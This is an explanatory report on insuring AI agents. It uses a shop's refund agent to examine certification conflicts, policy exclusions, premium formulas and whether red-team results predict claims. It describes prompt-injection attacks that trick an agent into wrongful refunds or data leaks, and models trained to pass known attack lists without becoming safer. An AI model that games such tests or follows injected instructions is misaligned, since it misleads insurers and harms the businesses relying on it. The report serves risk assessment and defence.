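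How well the insurance restrains AIUC depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would lose $40,000 in fees by refusing to certify an agent, and that certifying it would add $100,000 to expected insurance claims.

| Share of the claims the company bears | Extra claims it pays | Gain or loss from certifying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | Loses $60,000 |
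| 40% | $40,000 | Breaks even |
| 10% | $10,000 | Gains $30,000 |

A certifier that paid all the claims would have a strong reason to refuse undeserved certificates, but one that paid only a tenth of them would profit from issuing such certificates, at least until its reputation suffered. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns commission on policies backed by another insurer and doesn't carry the full risk. Mindgard sells security testing for AI and may see AIUC as a rival, so its claim needs confirmation. If it is right, AIUC's argument is weaker than it appears, although the insurer behind the policies would still have a reason to watch the standard closely.

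The restraint also applies only to losses that the insurance covers. If a certified vendor buys no policy, or an agent harms people in a way the policy excludes, AIUC has only its reputation at stake. The argument that AIUC has money at stake is therefore weak for buyers who rely on the certificate without the insurance.

Helping with repairs creates a different problem. If AIUC's staff advise the shop to filter suspicious messages and AIUC's testers then attack the filter, the company is partly testing its own advice. Even honest testers may share their colleagues' assumptions about how an attacker would behave. A separate red team would be less likely to make the same assumptions.

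### How far the safeguards go

The outside auditors are the main safeguard. Schellman says it only assesses the companies it audits and does not advise them, which avoids one common conflict of interest. But AIUC accredits the auditors, and each vendor chooses and pays its own. Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls. AIUC reviews each audit, which offers some protection against a lenient auditor, but not when the leniency also benefits AIUC.

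Buyers should also check what an auditor's other credentials cover. Schellman says it was the first certification body accredited for ISO 42001 by ANAB, an American accreditation body. This accreditation is relevant, but it doesn't mean ANAB oversees audits under AIUC-1.

ISO 42001 separates the roles more clearly. One organisation publishes the standard, certification bodies assess companies against it, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes the rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing for bodies that certify AI management systems. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation board, requires a certification body to keep authority over its decisions to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. Under AIUC-1, AIUC makes these decisions and the auditor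 provides a report.

That separation doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because companies seeking ISO certificates also pay the bodies that certify them. It doesn't make the ISO certificate better evidence about an agent that pays refunds, either. The shop might reasonably prefer a test by a company with a conflict of interest to an impartial review that never tests the agent, but it should treat the two as different kinds of evidence.

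AIUC has disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and argues that institutions should be free to use other frameworks. It publishes its standard's requirements and a history of changes, so outsiders can see whether the standard gets weaker. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC too, because if its testers overlook a type of attack, every agent they certify may be vulnerable to it, and an insurer that covers only certified agents could have that weakness throughout its portfolio.

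*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter safeguards for audits of AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting. The paper also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw accreditation. Two of the paper's many listed authors work at AIUC, although it notes that not every author endorses every claim. AIUC-1 already includes disclosure of financial relationships, but vendors can still choose among the auditors, and no outside body accredits them.

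Some proposals would have the state license private verification organisations, which would compete to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still choose who judges them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurers assessing the risk have their own capital at stake. This would strengthen AIUC's argument about incentives, because a developer could no longer take the certificate and decline the insurance. But an insurer can only price the harm it might have to pay for, so if a disaster would cost far more than the policy's limit, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the excess.

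An insurer could improve things today by choosing the red team itself and paying it the same fee whatever it finds. The shop would still pay for the testing through its premium, but it could not pick the most lenient testers.

AIUC could also let an outsider submit agents with planted faults, without telling the testers or auditors which ones they were, and publish how many received a certificate. Buyers could then judge how far to trust a certificate without needing to know whether faulty agents passed because of poor skill or a conflict of interest.

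## How do insurers turn red-team results into terms and prices?

The shop has attached its red team's report to an insurance application. How much the report affects the offer depends on the policy, because some insurers ask for no technical tests while others won't offer cover without them.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

The shop's existing policies may already cover some of the harm its agent could do, since most insurers' exposure to AI agents is still silent, meaning that their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Under silent cover, the insurer never asked about the agent, so red-team results don't affect the price.

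Insurers may also underestimate the risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard generative AI exclusions drafted by the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy forms for the industry. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big I, describes them. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. The third is for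 separate policies covering products and completed work.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, including anything trained on data that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it does not distinguish a program that writes text from an agent that spends money. An exclusion also applies regardless of how well the agent did in its tests.

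Some insurers have gone further. Big I quotes an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley that covers the use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, the exclusion could rule out a claim because a supplier or a thief had used AI.

The standard exclusions are optional, and it is hard to tell how many policies contain them. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells AI cover to businesses that lose it through such exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. The law firm Fenwick compares the spread of AI exclusions to what happened with cyber risk,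 which insurers first covered under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded, and eventually covered under separate policies.

The exclusions probably make little difference when the refund agent issues a wrongful refund. The refund is the shop's own financial loss, not an injury to somebody else, so general liability insurance would probably not have paid for it anyway. The shop would have to seek cover under a crime or cyber policy. The exclusions matter more if the agent leaks customer data, because the customers may sue.

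### Policies that name AI

Insurers sell affirmative cover either as an extension to an existing policy, often with its own lower limit, or as a separate policy. The policies below differ in what the insurer wants to know about the system.

| Provider | Limit | What the provider examines | What the policy covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million per insured, $5 million per model | A technical review of each system, governance documents, and data on lawsuits and incidents | Claims by third parties over AI errors, outputs and agents' actions |
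| Munich Re, with the insurer Mosaic | €15 million | How the developer builds and maintains the model, and its past performance | Financial losses when a model performs worse than a defined level |
| AIUC, for ElevenLabs | None given in the announcement | AIUC-1 certification, including adversarial tests | Losses caused by AI voice agents |
| Testudo | None given by Big I | No lengthy audits | Claims by third parties against businesses that use AI tools from a vendor |

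Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes a policy that the agency sells on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's. Armilla (2026) announced the policy's $25 million limit in January, nine months after launching its first AI liability policy. Armilla's *Assess Risk* lists red-teaming exercises among the company's assessments, but the product page doesn't state how many attacks a system must face or what rate of successful attacks would disqualify it.

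Armilla gives the example of a retailer whose chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist. Customers bring a class action, and the insurer pays the settlement and agreed legal costs above a deductible, the part of the loss that the policyholder bears. Air Canada faced a similar claim from a single customer. The policy covers claims by third parties. If a thief persuades a shop's AI agent to pay a $2,000 refund, nobody sues the shop, so the policy would probably not cover the loss.

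A data leak could lead to claims that the policy does cover. But Armilla calls this cover "Non-Breach Privacy & Data Leakage", so the shop should ask whether a leak that an attacker provoked would count as a breach and fall to its cyber insurer instead. In February 2026 Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a joint structure that pairs Chaucer's cyber cover with Armilla's AI liability policy, which may reduce the risk that neither insurer pays for such a loss.

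Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI models since 2018 and relies mainly on performance data. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff first examine how the developer builds, updates and monitors a model. They then use its past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. Slides from Munich Re (2023) show that the data review includes stress-test results and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The slides describe the product as insurance against "errors above expectation".

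If a model normally makes mistakes in 2% of cases, a policy might pay only when the rate rises above 3%. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* reports that the cover from Mosaic and Munich Re uses such automatic triggers. They suit frequent, small errors, which Munich Re describes as "high frequency, low severity events". The shop could use such a policy for mistakes with honest customers. The policy would not suit a mass data leak, because if a leak has never happened, there is no performance history for setting a threshold.

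AIUC gives adversarial tests a much larger role. ElevenLabs says it was the first company to go live with a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, and that the certification tests produce the risk profiles insurers need. Fortune reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe the system is, but neither source explains how a test result changes a premium.

Big I reports that Testudo's policy, by contrast, doesn't involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". Skipping them will appeal to busy companies, but makes it harder for Testudo to tell careful applicants from careless ones. Testudo reduces the problem by limiting whom it covers. It planned to insure businesses that use a vendor's AI tools, but not developers that sell AI products or customise a model to build their own.

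### From questionnaire to retest

No two insurers handle applications in quite the same way, but Trout and colleagues describe a process that the refund agent could follow.

It starts with a questionnaire. The underwriter asks whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much people supervise it. Some of the most useful questions concern the staff in charge. An underwriter might ask whether the manager responsible can explain the "rule of two", which allows an agent to have at most two of these three powers:

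- It processes input from people or sources that the business doesn't trust.
- It has access to private data.
- It communicates externally or makes significant changes to internal systems.

The refund agent has all three, because it reads messages from strangers, opens order records and pays out money. An attacker's message could therefore lead directly to a leak or a payment. The shop has to read customers' messages, and an agent that couldn't pay refunds would be of little use. But the shop could sharply reduce the agent's access to private data.

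Applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, either because they misunderstand a question or want a lower price. Insurers can check the answers with technical tests. The underwriter could accept the shop's report of 300 clean attempts or commission another test. Trout and colleagues recommend testing with long conversations as well as single messages, since a model that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message. They also suggest lower premiums for applicants that give testers deeper access.

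Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time in between to fix problems, and want the insurer to help fix them. A policyholder that doesn't fix a problem would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. Even after someone has patched a weakness, the underwriter should ask how long it had existed and whether similar ones remain.

The insurer then decides on the terms, which can matter more than the premium. One common term is an aggregation clause, which determines when several losses count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The refund agent raises the same question on a smaller scale. If forty thieves use one trick to obtain $2,000 each, and the deductible is $5,000 per loss, the result depends on how the policy counts them:

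- As forty separate losses, every refund falls below the deductible, and the insurer pays nothing.
- As one loss of $80,000, the insurer pays $75,000.

A red-team report can help the parties write this clause. For example, if the testers found that one template works with many accounts, the shop should make sure losses from the same trick count together.

The insurer may also exclude failures of the underlying model, to avoid paying thousands of policyholders for one supplier's defect. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions but admit that they are hard to apply without detailed records. After a loss, an investigator might repeat the attack on the model without the shop's instructions to see whether the fault lay in the model or the instructions. It could easily lie in both, since a jailbreak may work because the model is easy to manipulate and because the shop gave it too much authority.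 A shop that buys a policy with this exclusion should therefore check that it doesn't remove cover for most of the losses the red team was looking for.

After setting a price, the insurer should keep checking the agent. Trout and colleagues propose repeating tests roughly quarterly and eventually getting data directly from model suppliers. These data could show which model version the shop uses, whether it has switched off a content filter, and how often the agent makes payments. The insurer would then learn of a change within days instead of at the next retest, but it would still need a new test to measure the change's effect on the agent's resistance to attacks.

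### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues also set out a pricing formula. Their lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers based their prices on technical tests. The formula is a sketch rather than a finished method:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of losses, and multiplying that by severity gives the expected loss. The remaining factors adjust the expected loss for the system's design and safeguards, the industry, and accumulation risk.

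For an ordinary error, the calculation is straightforward. Let a performance evaluation find that the refund agent overpays in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with honest customers, by an average of $50. With 200,000 conversations a year, the shop can expect 20 overpayments and a loss of $1,000. If the system factor is 0.9 because the shop has good controls, the sector factor is 1, the accumulation factor is 1.2 and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is:

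$1,000 × 0.9 × 1 × 1.2 / 0.9 = $1,200

The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, so a real premium would be higher.

Performance evaluations supply the probability in this formula, and red teaming helps supply the severity. That division works less well for attacks, because a test without an adversary can't show how often thieves will succeed. The underwriter has to take that rate from the red team and apply it to the 200 attacks a year instead of the 200,000 conversations. A 1% attack success rate then predicts two wrongful refunds a year, whereas applying it to every conversation would wrongly predict 2,000.

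The number of attacks is harder to get, because neither kind of test measures it. The shop's fraud records are one source, but a trick that spreads online could make them useless within a week. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI.

The system factor can also lead to double counting. If the shop had a prompt filter during the test, the attack success rate already reflects its effect, and a discount for the filter would count the same benefit twice. Discounts are easier to justify for protections that the tests didn't measure. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

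They also want discounts to reflect how protections work. Some defences against prompt injection look for suspicious text, which a creative attacker can disguise. Others, such as CaMeL, separate the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that text in a delivery note cannot redirect the agent. This separation doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an underwriter has good reason to charge less when an agent uses it, even if both kinds of defence have a clean test result.

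### Does red teaming limit the worst loss?

The most important claim behind the formula is that red teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution". Trout and colleagues argue that testers can find the most sensitive data an agent will leak and the most damaging instructions it will follow. They say that an agent that withstands sustained pressure to leak customer data has a meaningfully lower risk of very large losses.

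The worst failure that a red team finds gives a lower bound on the worst possible loss, not an upper bound. If testers trick a refund agent into paying $300, the underwriter knows that a thief could get at least $300, but not whether a thief could get $30,000. If the testers find nothing, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't help the underwriter.

Trout and colleagues compare red teaming to crash tests, but crash tests support broader conclusions. An engineer who crashes a car at 40 miles per hour has good physical reasons to expect less damage at 20. Attacks on a language model can't be ranked in the same way, because a clumsy request may succeed where an ingenious one failed. A model that withstands the hardest attack the testers could devise may therefore still fail against an easier one.

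Permissions and payment caps limit the size of a loss if the software enforces them correctly. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $500, one refund can't cost more than $500, even if the model outputs a larger amount. If the agent can open only one customer's records per conversation, a single conversation can't expose the whole database.

The strongest reply on behalf of Trout and colleagues is that insurers rarely need a strict bound. They need to know how likely large losses are, and a skilled team's sustained failure to break a system is evidence that such losses are less likely. That is correct, and the effect can be large. Imagine an underwriter who thinks there is a 20% chance that some trick would expose the shop's whole database, and that thieves would find any such trick within a year. The expected loss from a $2 million leak is then $400,000. A red team that finds 90%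 of such weaknesses now tries and fails. The chance that one exists falls to:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

The expected loss falls to about $49,000, which justifies a much lower premium if the shop can show how often the team finds weaknesses of this kind.

But the worst loss is still $2 million. An insurer that wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200 would have to plan for that full amount if this were its only policy, because a 2.4% chance is about one in 41. To bring the chance below one in 200, the team would have to find about 98% of such weaknesses. Pooling many policies would reduce the capital needed for each, but less so if one trick works against many of the policyholders.

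Red teaming can therefore make very large losses less likely, but it can't reduce the largest possible loss. It can also show that the largest possible loss is higher than the underwriter thought. If testers discover that the refund agent can reach the whole customer database when the shop believed it could see only recent orders, the underwriter has to price in a possible $2 million leak.

The expected loss depends on the average severity of an incident. Even if a red team did find the worst possible loss, an insurer that used that figure as the severity in the formula would overcharge the shop, because most incidents cost much less. The worst case helps to determine the limit and the reserve.

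### Pricing the refund agent

The shop's 300 attempts without a success give an underwriter an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate, so 200 attacks a year could produce about two successes. The expected loss is then $4,000 a year if each success is a wrongful refund, or $4 million if each is a mass leak. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because the test result doesn't show which failure a successful attack would cause.

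An insurer that always charged for the upper bound would lose its safest customers. An underwriter who started with no opinion about the success rate could instead use the standard estimate 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean attempts. With 300 clean attempts, the estimate is 1 in 302, or about 0.66 successes a year. The expected annual loss is then about $1,300 for refunds, but still about $1.3 million for leaks.

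The shop could try to get a better price by testing more. With about 30,000 clean attempts, the upper bound would fall to 1 in 10,000. Wrongful refunds would then cost at most $40 a year, but leaks alone could still cost $40,000. The testing would take 15,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $1.5 million.

Removing a permission is a far cheaper way to lower the price. Suppose the $2 million leak consists of 20,000 customers' records at $100 each. If the agent can open only the records of the customer it is talking to, a successful attack exposes one customer instead of 20,000. Even at the 1% bound, two such leaks a year would cost $200 in total.

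That figure assumes the restriction never fails. If it failed in one successful attack out of a thousand, mass leaks would average 0.002 a year and add $4,000. Nearly all of the remaining cost would come from this possible failure, so the shop should concentrate its next tests on the restriction.

| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass leaks, after 300 clean attempts | 2 | $4 million |
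| Mass leaks, after 30,000 clean attempts | 0.02 | $40,000 |
| Leaks after 300 clean attempts, with access to one customer's records | 2 | $200 |
| The same, if the restriction fails in 1 of 1,000 successful attacks | 2 | About $4,200 |
| Wrongful refunds of $2,000, after 300 clean attempts | 2 | $4,000 |
| Wrongful refunds with a $500 cap, after 300 clean attempts | 2 | $1,000 |

A $500 cap reduces the cost of wrongful refunds by three-quarters. To get the same reduction from testing alone, the shop would need 1,200 clean attempts instead of 300. The cap works this well only if a thief can't collect four $500 refunds, so the payment tool should limit the total per customer as well as the size of each payment. Thieves could still open several accounts, and honest customers with expensive orders would have to wait for staff.

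The insurer could also set a policy limit, but the shop would bear any loss above it. Even a low limit doesn't make leaks easy to insure on the basis of 300 attempts. At the 1% bound, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the year's 200 attacks succeeds. If every success were a mass leak, a policy that paid no more than $100,000 a year for leaks would have an expected payout of about $87,000. Few shops would pay that much or more for $100,000 of cover. If access is restricted to one customer's records and the restriction fails as rarely as in the table, the chance of a mass leak in a year falls to about 0.2%, and the same cover becomes affordable.

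An underwriter who wants to cover leaks should therefore have a red team attack the restriction and make it a condition of the policy. The 300 attempts may be enough to price cover for wrongful refunds, but the expected loss is at most $4,000 a year, so the shop might prefer to bear that loss itself.

### Prices based on what an agent did

A red team shows what an agent does under attack. An insurer could also look at records of the tools the agent used and the messages it sent during each task. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a method for using these records to set prices. They argue that an insurer shouldn't charge every user of a model the same amount, because the same action could be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank.

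Their method first sorts each action into a category, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five properties:

- whether anyone can reverse it
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain it is
- how late in the task it comes
- how clearly a loss could be traced to it

The score multiplies its other factors by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the score. This is questionable for the shop, because an agent that reads the wrong customer's record may have taken the first step towards a leak.

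The method combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the insurer's expected payment:

expected payment = p × v × (1 − r) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

The insurer's expected payment is the product of four numbers: the chance of a claim, a factor for how clearly the agent caused the loss, the share of the loss that the customer does not keep, and the loss above the deductible, capped at the policy limit. For a $2 million leak with a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the capped loss is $1 million. If the chance of a claim is 1%, the causation factor is 0.8 and the customer keeps 10%, the expected payment is $7,200. The premium is this amount plus a percentage of it and a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

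Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks from four types of customer and on 1,000 real records of coding agents from the SWE-smith collection. In the simulation, a single price for all users of a product differed from the calculated loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the action records. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial businesses received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. As the low-risk customers left, the price for everyone else rose, an effect known as adverse selection.

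Losses fell only when the system used the records to decide when to stop an agent for review, not just to set more accurate prices. On the coding records, this cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection.

The pricing result is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims data, so they calculated each loss with their own rules and measured how closely each price matched it. This favors a method that uses the same information as the rules over one that uses only the product the customer bought. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses. They present the work as a comparison of pricing policies, not as a source of final rates.

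The risk score predicted failure only moderately well. On 5,000 coding records, it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model reached 68%, but the researchers preferred a score that customers and claims staff could inspect. Almost all of their real data came from coding, and they had only 41 records for financial businesses, the hardest customer type to price.

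Even with accurate measurement, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administrative costs 4.5% of the time when they included no extra charge for severe losses. The largest charge raised that to about 80%, but fewer customers bought cover. The method is meant only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, such as the refund agent, and not for a general assistant that can do anything its user asks.

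Action records could complement red teaming. The shop could give the insurer the records from its 300 attempts as well as the result. If they showed that the payment tool had blocked 12 wrongful refunds, the underwriter would know that the clean result depended on the tool. Records of ordinary work could show how often the agent opens files it doesn't need. Neither set of records would reveal an attack that nobody has tried, so the insurer would still have to decide how much of the database the agent should be able to reach.

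## Do red-team results predict insured losses?

An underwriter who gives the shop a discount for 300 clean attempts is assuming that businesses with clean results make fewer or smaller claims. No research paper posted since June 2025 appears to compare AI systems' red-team scores with later claims or incidents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on such tests, but they expect the industry to learn which evaluation methods predict losses only after it has sold cover for some time. Reuters reports that claims data on AI losses is still relatively scarce, so such a comparison may not have been possible yet.

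### The missing study

Researchers would need a large group of businesses with similar AI agents, such as agents that handle refunds. One team would test every agent in the same way, and researchers would then check whether the businesses whose agents scored poorly lost more money.

Testing whether red-team results predict insured losses requires data on businesses that did badly in red teaming. An insurer that rejects every applicant with poor results never learns what those applicants would have claimed, so it can't tell from its own records whether it was right to reject them.

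The score also has to suit the purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming is meant to find examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought of, not to measure anything. Engineers can use those examples, but researchers can't use them to rank businesses. A pass or fail result wouldn't work well either, because agents with very different failure rates can all get through 300 attempts without failing. The number of hours a skilled team needs to break each agent might distinguish them better.

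A year is the natural follow-up period because most policies last a year, but few agents stay the same for that long. The researchers could retest every quarter and match each loss to the latest score. They should also score the agents again after any repairs, because the earlier score would make the shop look riskier than it is.

Claims are a slow and incomplete measure of losses. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. Small losses can also be missing from the data, since a $2,000 refund under a policy with a $5,000 deductible would never become a claim. Researchers testing whether red-team results predict losses should therefore record every incident and its cost, and adjust for how much each business uses its agent.

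The number of claims they need depends mostly on how strongly the score predicts them. Suppose half the businesses score well and half score badly, and the poor scorers make R times as many claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need roughly this many claims:

claims needed ≈ 31 / (ln R)²

Working out how many policies would produce a given number of claims requires a claim rate. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), a model of how insurers check their customers' security, uses a data breach frequency of around 0.015 for information firms. The table is based on two assumptions, that this frequency is annual (1.5% a year) and that AI claims are as common as these breaches.

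| How often poor scorers claim, compared with good scorers | Claims needed | Policies needed, each followed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as often | 65 | 4,300 |
| 1.5 times as often | 190 | 12,700 |
| 1.15 times as often | 1,600 | 107,000 |

These figures are for claims of any size. Trout and colleagues want red teaming mainly to indicate how bad the worst losses could be, which would be much harder to check. If one claim in 20 is very large, detecting that poor scorers have twice as many such claims would take about 87,000 policies instead of 4,300.

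Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that red teaming prevents losses, because careful managers may both commission tests and restrict what their agents can do. This doesn't matter if an insurer only wants to set prices, but it does if the insurer makes testing a condition of cover. In that case, the insurer could randomly choose which policyholders get quarterly red teaming and compare their losses with everyone else's.

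### What cyber insurers know about tests and claims

Cyber insurance is the closest field in which to look for evidence, because it has a much longer claims record than AI insurance and many of its customers already pay for penetration tests.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, analysts divided the chance of a claim or reported incident at companies without the measure by the chance at companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the measure were twice as likely to have a claim or reported incident.

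| Security measure | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Fixing high-severity software flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

The fake emails are the closest of these measures to red teaming, since the company simulates an attack on its own staff to see who falls for it. None of the ten highest-ranked measures was a penetration test.

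The ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because the companies described their own security and the analysts considered each measure in isolation. The 4% of companies that didn't enforce secure settings probably neglected other things too, so the 5.58 ratio may reflect general carelessness. Such comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. Companies that required a second proof of identity for all administrator accounts were slightly more likely to have an incident than those that didn't. The extra check is unlikely to have caused break-ins, but companies at greater risk may have adopted it sooner.

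Marsh McLennan published another study in 2025, covering thousands of organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), organisations that ran red-team tests and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, had consistently better outcomes. Musselwhite (2025) reports that organisations that regularly held tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. An effect this small corresponds to the last row of the sample-size table, so a new AI insurer would be unlikely to detect it in its own claims. The 13% figure also doesn't separate the effect of red teaming from that of the drills.

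The main limitation of these studies is that they recorded whether a company ran a test but not the result. A company whose testers broke in within an hour counts the same as one whose testers tried for a month and failed. An underwriter with a red-team report needs to know whether that difference predicts claims.

Outside scans come closer, because they produce a score. Bitsight rates companies' security from signs visible on the internet. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, and found a statistically significant correlation with Bitsight's data. Bitsight sells the data, and with a sample that large even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. The comparison also used incidents rather than insurance claims. Still, this is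 some evidence that a technical score can predict something an insurer cares about.

### The best and worst cyber insurers

Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios, or claims costs divided by premiums, among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The gap between the quarter of groups with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest was 53 percentage points in 2019 and grew to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They take this as a sign that better insurers choose their customers more carefully and help them avoid losses.

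The gap can't show how much testing contributed, partly because Trout and colleagues sorted the insurers by the result they wanted to explain. Even 20 equally skilled insurers would have a best five and a worst five every year. If luck alone made the insurers' ratios vary with a standard deviation of 22 points, the gap between the two groups would average about 53 points, the same as in 2019. A ransomware surge could easily make luck more important, since a few huge claims can sharply raise an insurer's ratio for the year.

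Prices affect the loss ratio too. Suppose two insurers each pay $60 million in claims, but one collects $100 million in premiums and the other $150 million. Their loss ratios are 60% and 40%, although their customers lost the same amount. Trout and colleagues recognise higher premiums later helped narrow the gap, but they don't think accurate pricing can explain all of it. They may be right, but good insurers also refuse risky customers, insist on security measures and give advice, so the gap would be weak evidence about testing even if luck and prices played no part.

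They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by around 70% over four years at insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. This is more encouraging, though companies that buy insurance may have been improving their security anyway.

### Can insurers make their customers safer?

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. One reason is that insurance can encourage the crime it covers, because ransomware is more profitable when victims have insurers who will pay. No test of a victim's software could predict the extra attacks.

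Trout and colleagues respond by citing successes in other industries. American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential claims records and used them to work out safer practices, and doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts consider the insurers' work a major cause.

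Nuclear insurers had very little data, but they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of once in 20,000 reactor-years was not. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers' engineers and their on-site inspections for the better estimate.

The nuclear case suggests that experts can sometimes predict losses by examining a system before there are many claims, which is encouraging for red teaming. But reactors change more slowly than AI systems, and they don't face hundreds of people a year trying to trick them. The successes also depended on cooperation. Anaesthetists' insurers shared their data, and nuclear operators set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) that rewards good safety with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues believe mutuals have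 the best record of combining effective safety rules with lasting cover, and largely blame competition for cyber insurance's weaker record.

These precedents are stronger evidence that insurers can reduce an agent's accidental mistakes than that they can reduce attacks on it, because attackers, unlike an anaesthetist's errors, adapt to the precautions taken against them.

### Why a good score may stop predicting losses

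**Developers can train an agent specifically to do well on the test.** If a better score lowers premiums, they have a reason to improve the score, which is fine if this also makes the agent safer. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles to do better in crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers set up, and a stronger car also protects people in real accidents. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to those redesigns.

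An AI model may learn to refuse only familiar attacks. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to any developer whose agent resists 99% of the attacks on a published list. One developer adds a check to its agent's payment tool, while another trains its model on the list. Both get the discount, but only the first is likely to make fewer claims.

An insurer can make this harder by changing the attacks at each retest. But a 2% success rate against this quarter's attacks isn't comparable with 2% against last quarter's, so the insurer loses the consistent record it needs to learn whether scores predict claims. To keep such a record, the insurer could leave a small, secret set of attacks unchanged for several years and use it only for measurement.

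**The riskiest businesses may be the most eager to buy cover.** Testing doesn't end adverse selection, because businesses know things about their own risk that a red team doesn't measure. Suppose 100 shops have agents that all get the same clean result. Eighty of the shops expect to lose $1,000 a year to thieves, while the other 20 have noticed customers sharing a refund trick online and expect to lose $6,000. The insurer correctly predicts an average loss of $2,000 across all 100 shops. But if all 20 of the higher-risk shops buy cover and only half of the others do, the average among buyers is about $2,700, a third more than the insurer predicted.

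Trout and colleagues report that demand for AI cover is concentrated among technology providers, investor-backed companies and professions that AI affects heavily, such as finance, law and medicine. These businesses may be riskier than others with the same red-team score, or they may use AI more. Fraud records and usage data, along with the red-team report, would help an insurer tell which explanation is right.

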